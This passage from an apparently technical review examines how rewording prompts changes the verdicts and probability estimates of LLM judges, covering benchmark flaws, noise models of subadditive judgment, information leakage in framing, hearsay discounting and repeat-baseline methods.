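Five templates make ten possible pairs, four of which include the reversed template. If the ten pairs are equally common, a perfect judge will appear to disagree with itself on 50 of the 125 factuality items. A screening step removed six pairs as not equivalent. If all six involved the reversed template, 44 false disagreements remain among 119 pairs, and a perfect judge would score 75 out of 119 for self-agreement, or 63.0 per cent. Eight of the nine judges scored between 62.9 and 63.2 per cent.

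Correcting for the reversal raised the scores of eight of the nine judges to 100 per cent. The ninth, a Mistral model, had the highest score before the correction (71 per cent) and the lowest after it (88 per cent). A judge that overlooks the reversal gives the same answer both times, so misreading the question raised its score before the correction.

A language model, GPT-4o-mini, screened the pairs by checking whether both instructions asked for the same thing. It approved 494 of the 500 pairs, including about 44 of the 50 reversed ones, so an automatic check of equivalence can evidently miss the fault it is meant to catch.

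The second fault hid any possible effect. In two of the tasks the judge chose between candidates A and B, and the correct candidate always came first. All nine judges answered A to every relevance item under every wording, and eight of them did the same on the preference items. This gave them perfect consistency scores, but a judge that always picked the first candidate without reading either would score just as well as an excellent one. Swapping the order of the candidates would have distinguished the two.

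The benchmark's 75 items also didn't come from the public datasets named as their sources, such as TruthfulQA and SummEval. Wording is most likely to change a verdict when the case is close, so if the substitute items were too easy, that might explain the perfect corrected factuality scores. The rebuilt benchmark, which uses real TruthfulQA statements, does find some loss of agreement. Reusing 75 items in hundreds of pairs also provides less independent evidence than using different items in each pair would.

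Even the first version's most striking result, on coherence, is now unusable because it came from the withdrawn data. Agreement ranged from 39 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 99 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The test also cut off each reply after 20 tokens (roughly 15 words), which could stop the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 before it reached a verdict.

In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) report that an apparent penalty for hedging in their pilot study disappeared in a larger, revised test. They tested whether GPT-4o-mini marks down correct answers that include a hedge such as "I think" or "probably", using English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. In the pilot, the model accepted 19 of 20 plain correct answers (95 per cent) but only 12 of 20 hedged ones (60 per cent). The pilot used only five questions, and some of the Hindi sentences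 were unnatural or ambiguous. After the researchers rewrote the templates and expanded the test to 320 questions, the model accepted 99.8 per cent of the plain answers and 99.9 per cent of the hedged ones.

A different effect remained after the repair. When the judge compared a plain and a hedged version of the same correct answer, it chose the plain version in 1,276 of 1,280 cases, even though it could declare a tie. So critics have to make the case for bad testing one study at a time. Faults in a test can hide effects as well as create them, so finding a fault doesn't show that the true effect is small.

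### How random error produces a regular bias

Random errors in probability estimates often don't cancel out over many judgments, because an estimate near 0 has more room to move up than down. Fintan Costello and Paul Watts worked out the consequences for human judgment in *Surprisingly Rational*.

They assume that a person estimates an event's probability by recalling m past cases and counting those in which the event happened. The person misreads each case with probability d, and is equally likely to mistake a hit for a miss as a miss for a hit. Let p be the true share of hits. The person counts a share 1 − d of the hits correctly and wrongly adds a share d of the misses, so the average estimate is

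p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = (1 − 2d)p + d

This pulls every estimate towards one half. Suppose 60 per cent of candidates fail a hard exam and d is 0.1. Candidates fail in three equally common ways: missing the exam, failing the written paper, and passing the written paper but failing the practical.

| Event | True probability | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.40 | 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.1 = 0.42 |
| Fail | 0.60 | 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.1 = 0.58 |
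| Each way of failing | 0.20 | 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.1 = 0.26 |

The estimates for pass and fail still sum to 1, because the error raises one by as much as it lowers the other. The estimates for the three ways of failing sum to 0.78, which is 0.20 more than the estimate for failing. In general, if n parts have a combined probability of p, their estimates sum to (1 − 2d)p + nd. The estimate for the whole is (1 − 2d)p + d, so the sum for the parts is higher by (n − 1)d. The estimates for two complementary events sum to (1 − 2d) + 2d, which equals 1 for any d.

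So the model yields both of the main patterns that support theory describes, subadditivity and coherent answers about simple pairs, without assuming that a detailed description brings more evidence to mind. The participants who gave 58 per cent for all natural causes of death and 73 per cent for the three parts would need an error rate of 7.5 per cent. That fit proves little, since some value of d will match almost any excess. Costello and Watts have a better argument, which uses combinations of estimates in which the errors should cancel. One of these is

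P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

which is 0 in probability theory. Each of the four estimates contributes one d, two of them with a plus sign and two with a minus, and the remaining terms cancel as well. In their experiments, people's individual estimates were biased, but the average of this combination came out close to 0. It is hard to see why that would happen if people were using rules of thumb unrelated to probability theory.

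The model does not easily explain Koehler and colleagues' experiment on students' majors, where the totals depended on the course. With a fixed error rate, it predicts a total of 1 + 2d for every course. It could explain the differences between courses only if the error rate depended on the evidence.

Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths applied the same method to language models in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 for the probabilities of 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England in 2025, and of combinations of the two events. They put the answers into eight expressions that should equal 0. The noise model predicts that an expression will deviate from 0 by d for each added term beyond the number of subtracted terms. The language models' answers followed that pattern, as people's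 do, and the larger models deviated less.

All four models are now long out of date, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. Even at the time, they didn't establish that noise was the cause. Zhu and Griffiths point out that someone who answers 0.5 to every question would produce a similar pattern. They also prefer another explanation, the Bayesian Sampler, in which a forecaster draws a few samples from memory and combines them with a prior guess centred on one half. With N samples and a prior of strength β, the average estimate is

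(Np + β) / (N + 2β)

This is the noise formula again, with d = β/(N + 2β). With eight samples and β = 1, d is 0.1, and a true probability of 0.6 again becomes 0.58. Average answers therefore can't show whether a forecaster is misreading its evidence or being sensibly cautious because it has little evidence.

### What the noise view predicts

If noise explains the flips, a judge's verdict should change about as often between two runs of the same prompt as between two wordings. Suppose a judge passes a borderline essay nine times in ten. Two runs of the same prompt then agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82, so they differ 18 per cent of the time. An experimenter who saw the verdict change at that same rate after rewording the instruction would have found no effect of wording, but would need to repeat the identical prompt to know this. In Hwang and colleagues' study, GPT-5-mini's answers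 conflicted far more often on opposite questions than on repeated ones, which is evidence against the noise explanation, though ordinary paraphrases might give a different result.

A repeat baseline doesn't test the Costello and Watts model, though. In that model the errors occur inside each estimate, where their random variation can average out while the bias remains. The variance of an estimate is d(1 − d)/m, where d is the chance of misreading a recalled case and m is the number of cases recalled. With d at 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.03 for 100 recalled cases and 0.003 for 10,000, but the average estimate for a true probability of 0.6 is 0.58 either way. A forecaster could therefore give almost the same number every time and still be subadditive because of noise. A better test is whether estimates for complementary events sum to 1 on average.

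Li and colleagues provide the data for such a test. Besides Qwen, they studied Jev, a commercial model from the company TypeSafe that answers questions with a probability instead of text. For each label X they also asked whether the label was "either Y or Z", the other two, which is the same event as "not X". The average true probability is one third for a single label and two thirds for the other two questions. An error rate of 0.14, chosen to fit the first row below, gives these predictions:

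| Question | Noise model | Jev's average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the label X? | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Is the label either Y or Z? | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Is the label not X? | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The model fits the first two rows well. Jev's probabilities for the three single labels sum to 1.14, as expected at this error rate, and "X" and "either Y or Z" sum to 1.00. But "X" and "not X" sum to 1.05. Neither noise of this kind nor variation between runs can explain why two descriptions of one event get different average answers. The absolute difference between 1 and the sum of "X" and "not X" averaged 0.064, whereas variation between runs alone would produce a difference of about 0.013.

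Qwen3.8-27B's results depend on the scoring method here too. When Li and colleagues used the probability of the next word, the probabilities for its three single labels summed to only 0.71. The noise model can't produce that sum, because it would require a negative error rate. The written probabilities summed to about 1.03, which the noise model can produce. But the sum of the written probabilities for "X" and "not X" differed from 1 by an average of 0.12, and in 57 of 480 pairs both probabilities were on the same side of one half.

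Other models may come closer to the prediction. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for complementary events summed to 1 almost perfectly. A fair test has to ask about the two events in separate prompts, because a model that has just written down the first probability can get the second by subtraction. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025), researchers asked a Gemma model for both probabilities in one prompt and let it reason first. The two answers nearly always summed to 1 and were more accurate than separate answers.

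## The case that different wording carries different information

Some researchers reject the idea that two descriptions of the same fact ought to get the same answer, an assumption shared by people who blame the model and people who blame the test. Speakers usually choose their words for a reason, and a listener can learn from the choice. If a teacher tells a parent that 20 per cent of the class failed, rather than that 80 per cent passed, the parent may reasonably suspect that 20 per cent is more than usual.

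### What a choice of words gives away

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, call this effect information leakage. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each must be true whenever the other is. They are information equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from which one the speaker chose. Sher and McKenzie argue that a rational listener has to respond identically only to descriptions that meet the second, stricter condition.

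Sher and McKenzie argue in *Framing Effects and Rationality* that a listener always learns how a fact was worded along with the fact itself. Someone saying "20 per cent failed" is a different event from someone saying "80 per cent passed". They are replying to the objection that a rational listener should ignore the difference between logically equivalent statements, since whatever follows from one also follows from the other.

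Sher and McKenzie's main hypothesis is that people tend to mention whichever quantity is above its reference point, meaning its earlier, expected or usual level. In one experiment, participants rolled a six-sided die six times and described the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. The dice were loaded so that unlikely results came up often enough to study. Three blacks is more than participants would expect with one black side and fewer than they would expect with five. When the result was three blacks and three whites, 83 per cent of those with one black side described it by the number of blacks, compared with 36 per cent of those with five.

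Speakers' choice of wording also reveals their opinions. Participants read about a research team that was either outstanding or hopeless, with the same success rate in both versions, and then described the team to a supervisor. They were more likely to give the success rate rather than the failure rate when the team was outstanding.

Listeners seem to pick up on these habits. In another of the experiments, participants had a full glass of water and an empty one. They poured water from one to the other, and the experimenter asked them for either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". They handed over the glass that had started out full more often when asked for a half-empty cup. Their answers to a later questionnaire showed that they had not guessed the experiment's purpose.

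### A worked example

In *Do People Explicitly Make a Frame Choice Based on the Reference Point?*, Honda, Shirasuna and colleagues (2018) asked 200 Japanese adults to imagine leaving a room for ten minutes and coming back to find 250 ml of water in a 500 ml glass. Half read that the glass had been empty before, and half that it had been full. In the first group, 40 per cent thought "half full" was the more natural description, compared with 21 per cent in the second. The rest chose "half empty".

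Now suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that the glass was empty or full before, and then hears a speaker call it "half full". Bayes' rule gives the new probability that it was empty:

P(empty before | "half full") = (0.40 × 0.5) / (0.40 × 0.5 + 0.21 × 0.5) = 0.656

If the speaker says "half empty", the calculation uses the other shares, 60 and 79 per cent:

P(empty before | "half empty") = (0.60 × 0.5) / (0.60 × 0.5 + 0.79 × 0.5) = 0.432

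The two descriptions are equally true of the same glass, but a rational listener's probability that it had been empty differs by 22 points depending on which one they hear. The gap shrinks if the listener already knows more. Someone who was 95 per cent sure that the glass had been empty should raise that to 97.3 per cent after "half full" and lower it to 93.5 per cent after "half empty", while someone who saw the glass when it was empty shouldn't change their estimate at all.

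Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, tested whether such inferences change people's evaluations. Students rated the value of a basketball player on a scale from 0 to 10. The average rating was 4.9 when the description said he had "made 40%" of his shots and 3.4 when it said he had "missed 60%". Other students read one of these descriptions and estimated what percentage of shots a typical player makes. Their average estimate was 42 per cent after "made" and 49 per cent after "missed", so the wording had changed their idea of what was normal.

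The researchers then passed each estimate to a new student, who read that the player had made 40 per cent and missed 60 per cent. Although these students all saw the same description, their ratings averaged 5.5 if the estimate came from someone who had read "made" and 4.5 if it came from someone who had read "missed". The inference alone therefore produced between half and two-thirds of the original effect, depending on the measure. The story also described the player's record as "quite unusual", which may have encouraged people to draw strong conclusions from the wording. In a second experiment, people who knew a lot about basketball showed a smaller framing effect, as the glass calculation would predict.

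The defence is weaker for choices between a sure option and a gamble. In an unpublished experiment by Sher and McKenzie, people read full descriptions of both programmes from the disease problem, chose one, and then described them to an imaginary committee. Among those who preferred the sure option, 81 per cent described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48 per cent of those who preferred the gamble. So describing the sure option this way is some evidence that the speaker favours it. But participants usually described the gamble in a mixture of lives saved and deaths, which the original problem does not do, and Sher and McKenzie say they don't know whether leakage matters much there.

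In 2014 the psychologist David Mandel offered another defence, that a number in ordinary speech often sets a minimum. Someone who says they have £20 for a taxi may well have £25. If "200 people will be saved" means at least 200, the programme might save more. If "400 people will die" means at least 400, it might save fewer than 200. On that reading the two sentences describe different programmes, and a person who takes the sure option in one version and the gamble in the other hasn't contradicted themselves. An experimenter can rule this reading out by writing "exactly 200".

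The same ambiguity can occur in a judge's prompt. If a program is described as having "passed 8 tests" or "failed 2 tests", the actual number of passes or failures may be higher. Giving the total, as in "passed 8 of 10", mostly removes the problem.

### Who wrote the prompt, and when

Language models learn from text whose writers chose their words for reasons like these, so the models may well have learned the same inferences. Whether those inferences are justified depends on where the words came from. An evaluator usually writes a judge's instruction once and applies it to thousands of responses. The instruction can't carry information about whether a particular response is harmful, because the evaluator would have used the same words either way. The evaluator is like a speaker in the glass example who always says "half full".

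Leakage therefore does little to excuse the contradictions that Hwang and colleagues found with their fixed pairs of opposite questions. A judge can learn from a fixed instruction how strict to be, which might justify different verdicts on borderline cases. The judge may not know that the instruction was fixed, which would explain why it mistakenly infers something from the wording, but would not make its verdicts more accurate.

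Remarks about a particular piece of work are different, because their writer may have seen the work and know something about it that the judge doesn't.

### Facts and hearsay

Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested a change of wording that clearly conveys information. The models read a one-sentence scene and gave the probability of a statement about it. In separate prompts, they also read an extra sentence that made the statement more or less likely. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. The prompt introduced the extra sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

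The experiment covered 13 models in 15 configurations, since two models ran in two ways each. Each configuration received 120 or 240 scenes, and every scene had a strengthening and a weakening sentence. Jhang measured how many points the probability moved in the intended direction. The table shows six of the configurations.

| Model | Movement when "learned" (points) | Reduction when "someone said" (points) | Moves in the wrong direction, learned → said |
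|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning effort | 28.3 | 4.1 | 5.0% → 7.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 5.4 | 9.2% → 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 3.1 | 7.9% → 12.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 20.0 | 4.8 | 16.3% → 22.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.6 | 2.0 | 14.6% → 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 0.9 | 16.3% → 19.2% |

In 13 of the 15 configurations, the probability moved less after the reported form than after the learned form. The difference was 2.0 to 8.9 points, or 11 to 37 per cent of the movement after the learned form. For the other two, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5 4B, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

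It is reasonable to discount hearsay, and a little algebra shows by how much. Call the extra sentence U. Let u be the probability of U before anyone mentions it, and r its probability after someone says it. Let a be the probability of the original statement if U is true, and b its probability if U is false. If the report matters only because of what it suggests about U, then

change when learned = (1 − u)(a − b)

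change when reported = (r − u)(a − b)

People joke, lie and make mistakes, so r is less than 1 and the second change is smaller. Suppose the chance of a festival is 0.2, and the chance of rain is 0.3 if there is a festival and 0.8 if there isn't. The chance of rain is then 0.70. It falls to 0.30 for someone who learns that there is a festival, and to 0.40 for someone who hears a rumour of one that is 80 per cent likely to be true.

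The formula also shows why a change in the opposite direction is hard to defend. Such a change requires r to be lower than u, which means that hearing the claim lowers the probability that it is true. A claim from a known liar might have that effect, but one from an anonymous "someone" shouldn't. Jhang suggests that "someone said" may hint that the writer doubts the claim. That could justify a large discount, but it is a weak reason to treat the claim as evidence against itself.

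One item concerned two college football players, and the extra sentence was that the players were ten years old. Gemma 4 26B's answer was 80 per cent without that sentence, 0 when the prompt presented it as something "learned", and 100 per cent when the prompt presented it as something "someone said". Sensibly dismissing an implausible rumour would not explain the rise to 100, because it would have left the answer at 80.

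In all seven configurations that Jhang compares, the share of moves in the wrong direction was higher after the reported form than after the learned form, by 2.5 to 5.8 points. Jhang concludes that reporting a fact changes the direction of the movement as well as its size. The change in direction is less well established than the average discount. Noise could account for part of it, because the probabilities before and after the extra sentence came from separate prompts, and when the typical movement shrinks, more answers will land on the wrong side of the starting point by chance. Even after the learned form, roughly half to three-quarters of the wrong-way moves were of 10 points or less. Some of the intended directions are also doubtful, since on a few items 12 or 13 of the 15 configurations moved the same "wrong" way.

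The discount also differed between strengthening and weakening sentences. GPT-6.1 Sol moved almost as far after a reported strengthening sentence as after a learned one (23.3 points against 25.9), but much less after a reported weakening sentence than after a learned one (16.5 against 24.7). This could be reasonable if the weakening sentences were more surprising, because a surprising rumour deserves more doubt. OLMo 2 showed the opposite pattern, which is harder to justify. Its response to strengthening sentences fell from 14.4 points to 4.7 when they were reported, while its response to weakening ones didn't change. The study can't show whether any model's discount was the right size, because nobody collected human probabilities for the same items.

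### Questions that lean towards an answer

The wording of a question can also suggest what the person asking believes. Kim and colleagues built *FramingQA* around such questions, keeping the facts of each case fixed. In one legal case, someone wants to bring a small claim against a national chain whose local branch has closed, and asks whom to sue. In the answer key, this is a "courts" question, not a "consumer" question.

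Some versions name a category, as in "Is this a consumer question?". Others add a premise that favours the category, such as the user's dissatisfaction with a store that closed permanently. In the paper's worked example, the model answered yes to the consumer question with and without that premise, and also to "Is this a courts question?".

On the information view, the model's behaviour is partly defensible. A person who asks "This is a consumer question, right?" probably believes that it is, and may have reason to. *FramingQA* treats that question as a paraphrase of "Is this a consumer question?", although the first wording expresses the belief much more openly. The answer key is also debatable, since a small claim against a shop could reasonably belong in both categories.

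But the defence fails when the model can already see the evidence. The premise about the closed store only repeats something in the user's message, so it adds no evidence. The user's hunch about the category is based on the same facts that the model has just read. The model is like the listener who saw the empty glass, so the wording should hardly change its judgment.

A model that can't work out the answer from the facts might do best to follow the user's hint. But it would then seem to confirm the user's own guess, which could be dangerous if the question is about a diagnosis.

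### When a difference in wording excuses a difference in judgment

Different wording justifies a different judgment if it gives the judge relevant information that the judge doesn't already have. The judgment should then change only in the direction and by the amount that this information warrants. If the wording adds no such information, the two descriptions provide the same evidence and should lead to the same judgment.

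To check whether wording carries information, a judge can ask whether the writer would have chosen different words had the facts been different. But Leong (2018) predicted that speakers would stop choosing their words by reference points when their interests conflict with the listener's. A developer who describes their own chatbot's answers to a judge may be in that position, so the judge has less reason to trust the developer's choice of words.

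The table applies the rule to the six kinds of redescription.

| Kind | What the wording might convey | Does it excuse a different judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "Successful" may suggest something better than a bare pass | Not if the judge knows the pass mark |
| Negation | "Did she fail?" may suggest that the person asking has cause for concern | Not if the judge can see the result; otherwise it may tip a doubtful case |
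| Complementary event | A question about failing may suggest that failure is a real risk | Slightly, if the person asking knows the student; not if the question comes from a fixed list |
| Gain or loss | "20 failed" may suggest that 20 is more than usual | Yes, for how good the result is, if the judge doesn't know the usual rate; hardly, for the next candidate's chances |
| Whole against parts | Mentioning a missed exam may reveal that absence counts as failing | Yes, if the forecaster didn't know that rule; not if it did |
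| Added label or background | "Second attempt" reveals something about the student's record | Yes, for a forecast of the result; no, for the mark on the script |

Several of these excuses apply only if the model doesn't know why it got one wording rather than the other. An experimenter can remove them by choosing the wording at random and telling the model so. If the answers still differ, information leaked by the choice of wording can't justify the difference.

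## Does rewording move a judge more than simply asking again?

Asking a judge the same question again gives a repeat baseline, which separates the effect of rewording from the judge's ordinary noise. Hwang and colleagues measured this baseline for only one judge, and their reworded questions were opposites. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the first version of *JudgeSense* and rebuilt it with ordinary paraphrases and a repeat baseline for every judge.

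### Four prompts for each item

The new benchmark has 880 items that people labeled in earlier projects. The judge marks a statement as factually correct or incorrect in 250 items and rates the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5 in another 250. It picks which of two passages is more relevant to a query about COVID-19 in a further 250, and which of two chatbot responses is better in the remaining 130.

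Each task has five versions of its instruction, and each item gets two of them. For coherence, one version is "Rate the coherence of this text from 1 (incoherent) to 5 (very coherent)". Another begins "How coherent is the following text?" and uses the same scale. The judge receives four prompts per item: wording A, wording A again, wording B, and wording B again. The text under judgment never changes. From the verdicts the researchers compute

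endpoint = agreement across wordings − repeat baseline

The endpoint is the share of items that get the same verdict under wordings A and B, minus the repeat baseline. The repeat baseline is the share of verdicts that match when the judge sees the identical prompt again. If rewording reduces agreement more than repetition does, the endpoint is negative, and its size is the additional loss from rewording.

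Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, gave 198 of the 250 summaries (0.792) the same coherence rating under both wordings. When it saw the same prompt twice, its ratings matched 499 times out of 500 (0.998). Agreement was 0.206 lower when the wording changed, a drop that run-to-run noise can hardly explain.

The researchers tested 25 judges from eight developers. They ran all but one at temperature 0 and turned off reasoning where they could. The table shows the average loss on each task.

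| Task | Judges counted | Average loss | Standard error | Clearly above 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 19 | 0.181 | 0.026 | Yes |
| Factuality | 24 | 0.057 | 0.012 | Yes |
| Preference | 20 | 0.045 | 0.012 | No |
| Relevance | 24 | 0.034 | 0.010 | No |

The standard errors account for the training data and methods that models from one developer share. Seven of the judges come from Alibaba, so they are weaker evidence than seven unrelated models would be. If the judges were independent, all four losses would be clearly above 0.02, the smallest loss the researchers consider important in practice. They chose that threshold after seeing the first judge's results. With a threshold of 0.05, only coherence would pass.

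The judges also differ widely from one another. Brackets in the next table mark losses that the researchers decline to interpret, for a reason explained below.

| Judge | Coherence: repeat baseline | Coherence: agreement across wordings | Coherence: loss | Factuality: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.902 | 0.840 | 0.062 | 0.016 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.904 | 0.832 | 0.072 | 0.044 |
| Mistral Medium | 0.978 | 0.892 | 0.086 | 0.092 |
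| Qwen3.7 Flash | 0.936 | 0.788 | 0.148 | 0.030 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.916 | 0.736 | 0.180 | 0.030 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.206 | 0.044 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.974 | 0.644 | 0.330 | 0.102 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.000 | 0.668 | 0.332 | 0.114 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.670 | 0.616 | (0.054) | 0.030 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.630 | 0.628 | (0.002) | 0.012 |

Coherence stands out partly because a judge with five options has more ways to change its answer than a judge with two. When the researchers counted ratings of 4 and 5 as "high" and the rest as "low", the average loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074, which is about 1.3 times the loss on factuality. Most of the changed ratings moved by one point. The judges were also bad at rating coherence. The best one matched the experts' rating on 45 per cent of the summaries, while always answering 4 would have matched 35 per cent.

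The small losses on preference and relevance don't prove that those judgments are stable, since a judgment can shift slightly without changing the choice between A and B. The loss also counts changes in either direction, so a large loss doesn't mean that one wording makes judges more generous than another.

### Why a noisy judge looks insensitive to wording

One of the two versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash in the study gave 157 of the 250 summaries (0.628) the same coherence rating under both wordings, well below the figure for Claude Haiku 4.5. But its ratings matched in only 315 of 500 repetitions of the same wording (0.630), so its loss is just 0.002. By that measure, rewording hardly affects it, even though more than a third of its ratings change whether the prompt is reworded or repeated.

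The algebra of the endpoint shows why one shouldn't trust that 0.002. Suppose a judge gives label k with probability pₖ under wording A and qₖ under wording B. Then, on average over many runs,

agreement across wordings = Σ pₖqₖ

repeat baseline = ½ Σ (pₖ² + qₖ²)

endpoint = −½ Σ (pₖ − qₖ)²

If a judge answers yes with probability 0.6 under wording A and 0.4 under wording B, two of its answers agree with probability 0.52 when the wording is repeated and 0.48 when it is changed, a loss of 0.04. If the same judge always gave its more probable answer, as it would at temperature 0 on fully deterministic hardware, it would answer yes under A and no under B, and the loss would be 1.00. The wording shifts the underlying probabilities by the same amount in both cases, but random variation makes the measured loss 25 times smaller in the first.

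For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the 95 per cent confidence interval includes losses of up to 0.062. A loss that large would occur if the new wording moved a quarter of the probability from one rating to another on every summary. The result is therefore compatible with anything from no effect of wording to a considerable one.

For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret a judge's result on a task if its repeat baseline is below 0.90. They adopted the rule after a pilot in which a wrong setting lowered the baseline to 0.864 and made the whole effect disappear. The rule excludes 11 of the 98 results, six of them on coherence. Since the baseline is also part of the endpoint, excluding low baselines could distort the averages, so they also computed the averages with every result included. The average loss is then 0.158 on coherence and 0.039 on relevance, and the other two averages barely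 change.

The endpoint is the negative of a sum of squares, so apart from chance it can never be positive, and it is zero only if the two wordings produce exactly the same probabilities. Almost any two prompts will differ slightly, so showing that a loss is greater than zero is not very informative, and the comparison with 0.02 matters more.

Noise had the same masking effect when the researchers ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside an agent harness, the software that lets a model work as an agent. The researchers couldn't set the temperature in the harness, which submitted the items in batches of fifty.

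| Task | Direct: repeated / reworded | Direct: loss | Harness: repeated / reworded | Harness: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 1.000 / 0.956 | 0.044 | 0.910 / 0.900 | 0.010 |
| Coherence | 0.998 / 0.792 | 0.206 | 0.684 / 0.560 | 0.124 |
| Relevance | 0.990 / 0.930 | 0.058 | 0.829 / 0.800 | 0.029 |
| Preference | 0.965 / 0.896 | 0.081 | 0.881 / 0.869 | 0.012 |

Under the harness, the loss fell by 40 to 86 per cent, but the judge became less reliable. It changed 44 per cent of its coherence ratings after a rewording, compared with 21 per cent when the researchers called it directly. The loss shrank because the repeat baseline fell even further than the agreement across wordings. This is one judge in one harness, but anyone who plans to use a judge inside an agent system would be wise to measure its reliability there.

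A high repeat baseline doesn't mean a judge is good, either. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had judges choose between two answers. Qwen 3 8B repeated its verdicts more reliably than any other judge they checked, scoring 0.992, but it also had the strongest preference for one position. Over pairs it saw in both orders, its split between the first and second answer was about 69 to 31 instead of even.

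### Do the two wordings ask the same thing?

If two instructions differ in meaning, a good judge may answer them differently. For the rebuilt *JudgeSense*, a program checked that both instructions in a pair require the same labels in the same direction, but no person or independent model checked that they require the same judgment. "Factually correct" and "accurate" might set slightly different standards, and so might "better" and "stronger" in the preference task.

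This objection is weakest for coherence, which has the largest loss. All five coherence instructions use the word "coherence" or "coherent" and describe 1 as incoherent and 5 as very coherent. They seem too similar in meaning to explain why a judge would change a fifth of its ratings.

Two other teams did have people check their wordings. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, took instructions in common use, had a model write four paraphrases of each, and tested five judges, including GPT-4o and Kimi K2.5. They measured agreement with kappa:

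κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The judges' kappa was 0.89 with identical prompts at a temperature near 0, but averaged 0.40 across the five wordings. Ten people given the same reworded instructions had a kappa of 0.80, so the paraphrases affected the models' judgments much more than people's.

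The drop looks far larger than the losses in *JudgeSense*, but part of the gap comes from using kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. If a judge answers yes 90 per cent of the time under both wordings, chance agreement is 0.82, so an observed agreement of 0.90 gives a kappa of 0.44. The paraphrases were also looser. People who rated whether two instructions set the same task gave an average of 76 out of 100. One pair used "understandable" in one instruction and "clear and easy to comprehend" in the other, though a response can be understandable without being easy. The effect also depended on the task. Kappa was 0.85 when gpt-oss-120B compared answers with a supplied correct answer, and 0.90 when Kimi K2.5 checked whether answers followed from supplied evidence.

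Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, set a stricter standard of equivalence. Their judges read a record of what an AI agent did and a written safety policy, then ruled the behaviour safe or unsafe. The researchers rewrote the policy by changing the sentence structure, substituting synonyms of equal force, or moving the exceptions from individual clauses to a section at the front. They used a rewrite only if all three annotators agreed that it preserved the policy's scope, exceptions, burden of proof and three other features. They then took the rate at which verdicts changed after a rewrite and subtracted the rate at which they changed when the same wording was repeated.

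| Judge | Verdicts that change on repetition | Extra changes after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8 points |

Wording had a clear effect on the first three judges. Moving the exceptions affected DeepSeek V3.2 most, changing an extra 9.1 per cent of its verdicts compared with simply asking again. GPT-5.4-mini changed about 8 per cent of its verdicts after a rewording, more than Claude Haiku 4.5 did, but most of those changes would have happened if it had been asked again with the same wording.

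GPT-5.6 Sol, the only large model in the group, changed its verdicts no more often after rewording than after repetition. It did respond to changes in the policy's meaning: when the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 59 per cent of its verdicts changed, all from unsafe to safe. Weng and colleagues still rate it "fragile", largely because 31 per cent of its changed verdicts concerned clear-cut cases under equivalent policies. But those changes may just be noise, since repetition changed its verdicts at least as often. The correction may, however, be slightly too strong for a judge this noisy, because the reference verdict for each item was the majority of three runs, which is steadier than the single runs used to measure the noise.

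### Direct and assembled probabilities

A model asked for a forecast gives a probability instead of a verdict, so it makes little sense to check whether two answers match exactly. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether a model's probability for an event matches the probability implied by its answers about the parts of the problem, and whether any mismatch remains after rewording.

In one item, three newspapers have reported on whether a textile plant will close. The prompt gives each paper's record of past reports. Papers are either careful, and right 85 per cent of the time, or careless, and right 55 per cent of the time. The model answers five questions in separate prompts: how likely the plant is to close, how likely one of the papers, the *Vigoum Gazette*, is to be careful or to be careless, and how likely the plant is to close in each of those cases. The answers should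 satisfy the law of total probability:

P(close) = P(careful) × P(close if careful) + P(careless) × P(close if careless)

The correct values are 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash compares the model's direct answer, P, with the figure assembled from its other answers, D. The gap between them is

r = ln[P / (1 − P)] − ln[D / (1 − D)]

This scale, called log-odds, stretches differences near 0 and 1. Near one half, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. If a model answered 0.36 directly but its answers about the parts implied 0.307, the gap would be 0.24.

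A gap can come from noise in the answers or from a real inconsistency. To separate them, Potash asked some items in three wordings, which began "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". If rᵢₖ is the gap for item i in wording k, and r̄ᵢ is the item's average over the three wordings, then

rewording noise² = average over items of the variance of rᵢₖ across wordings

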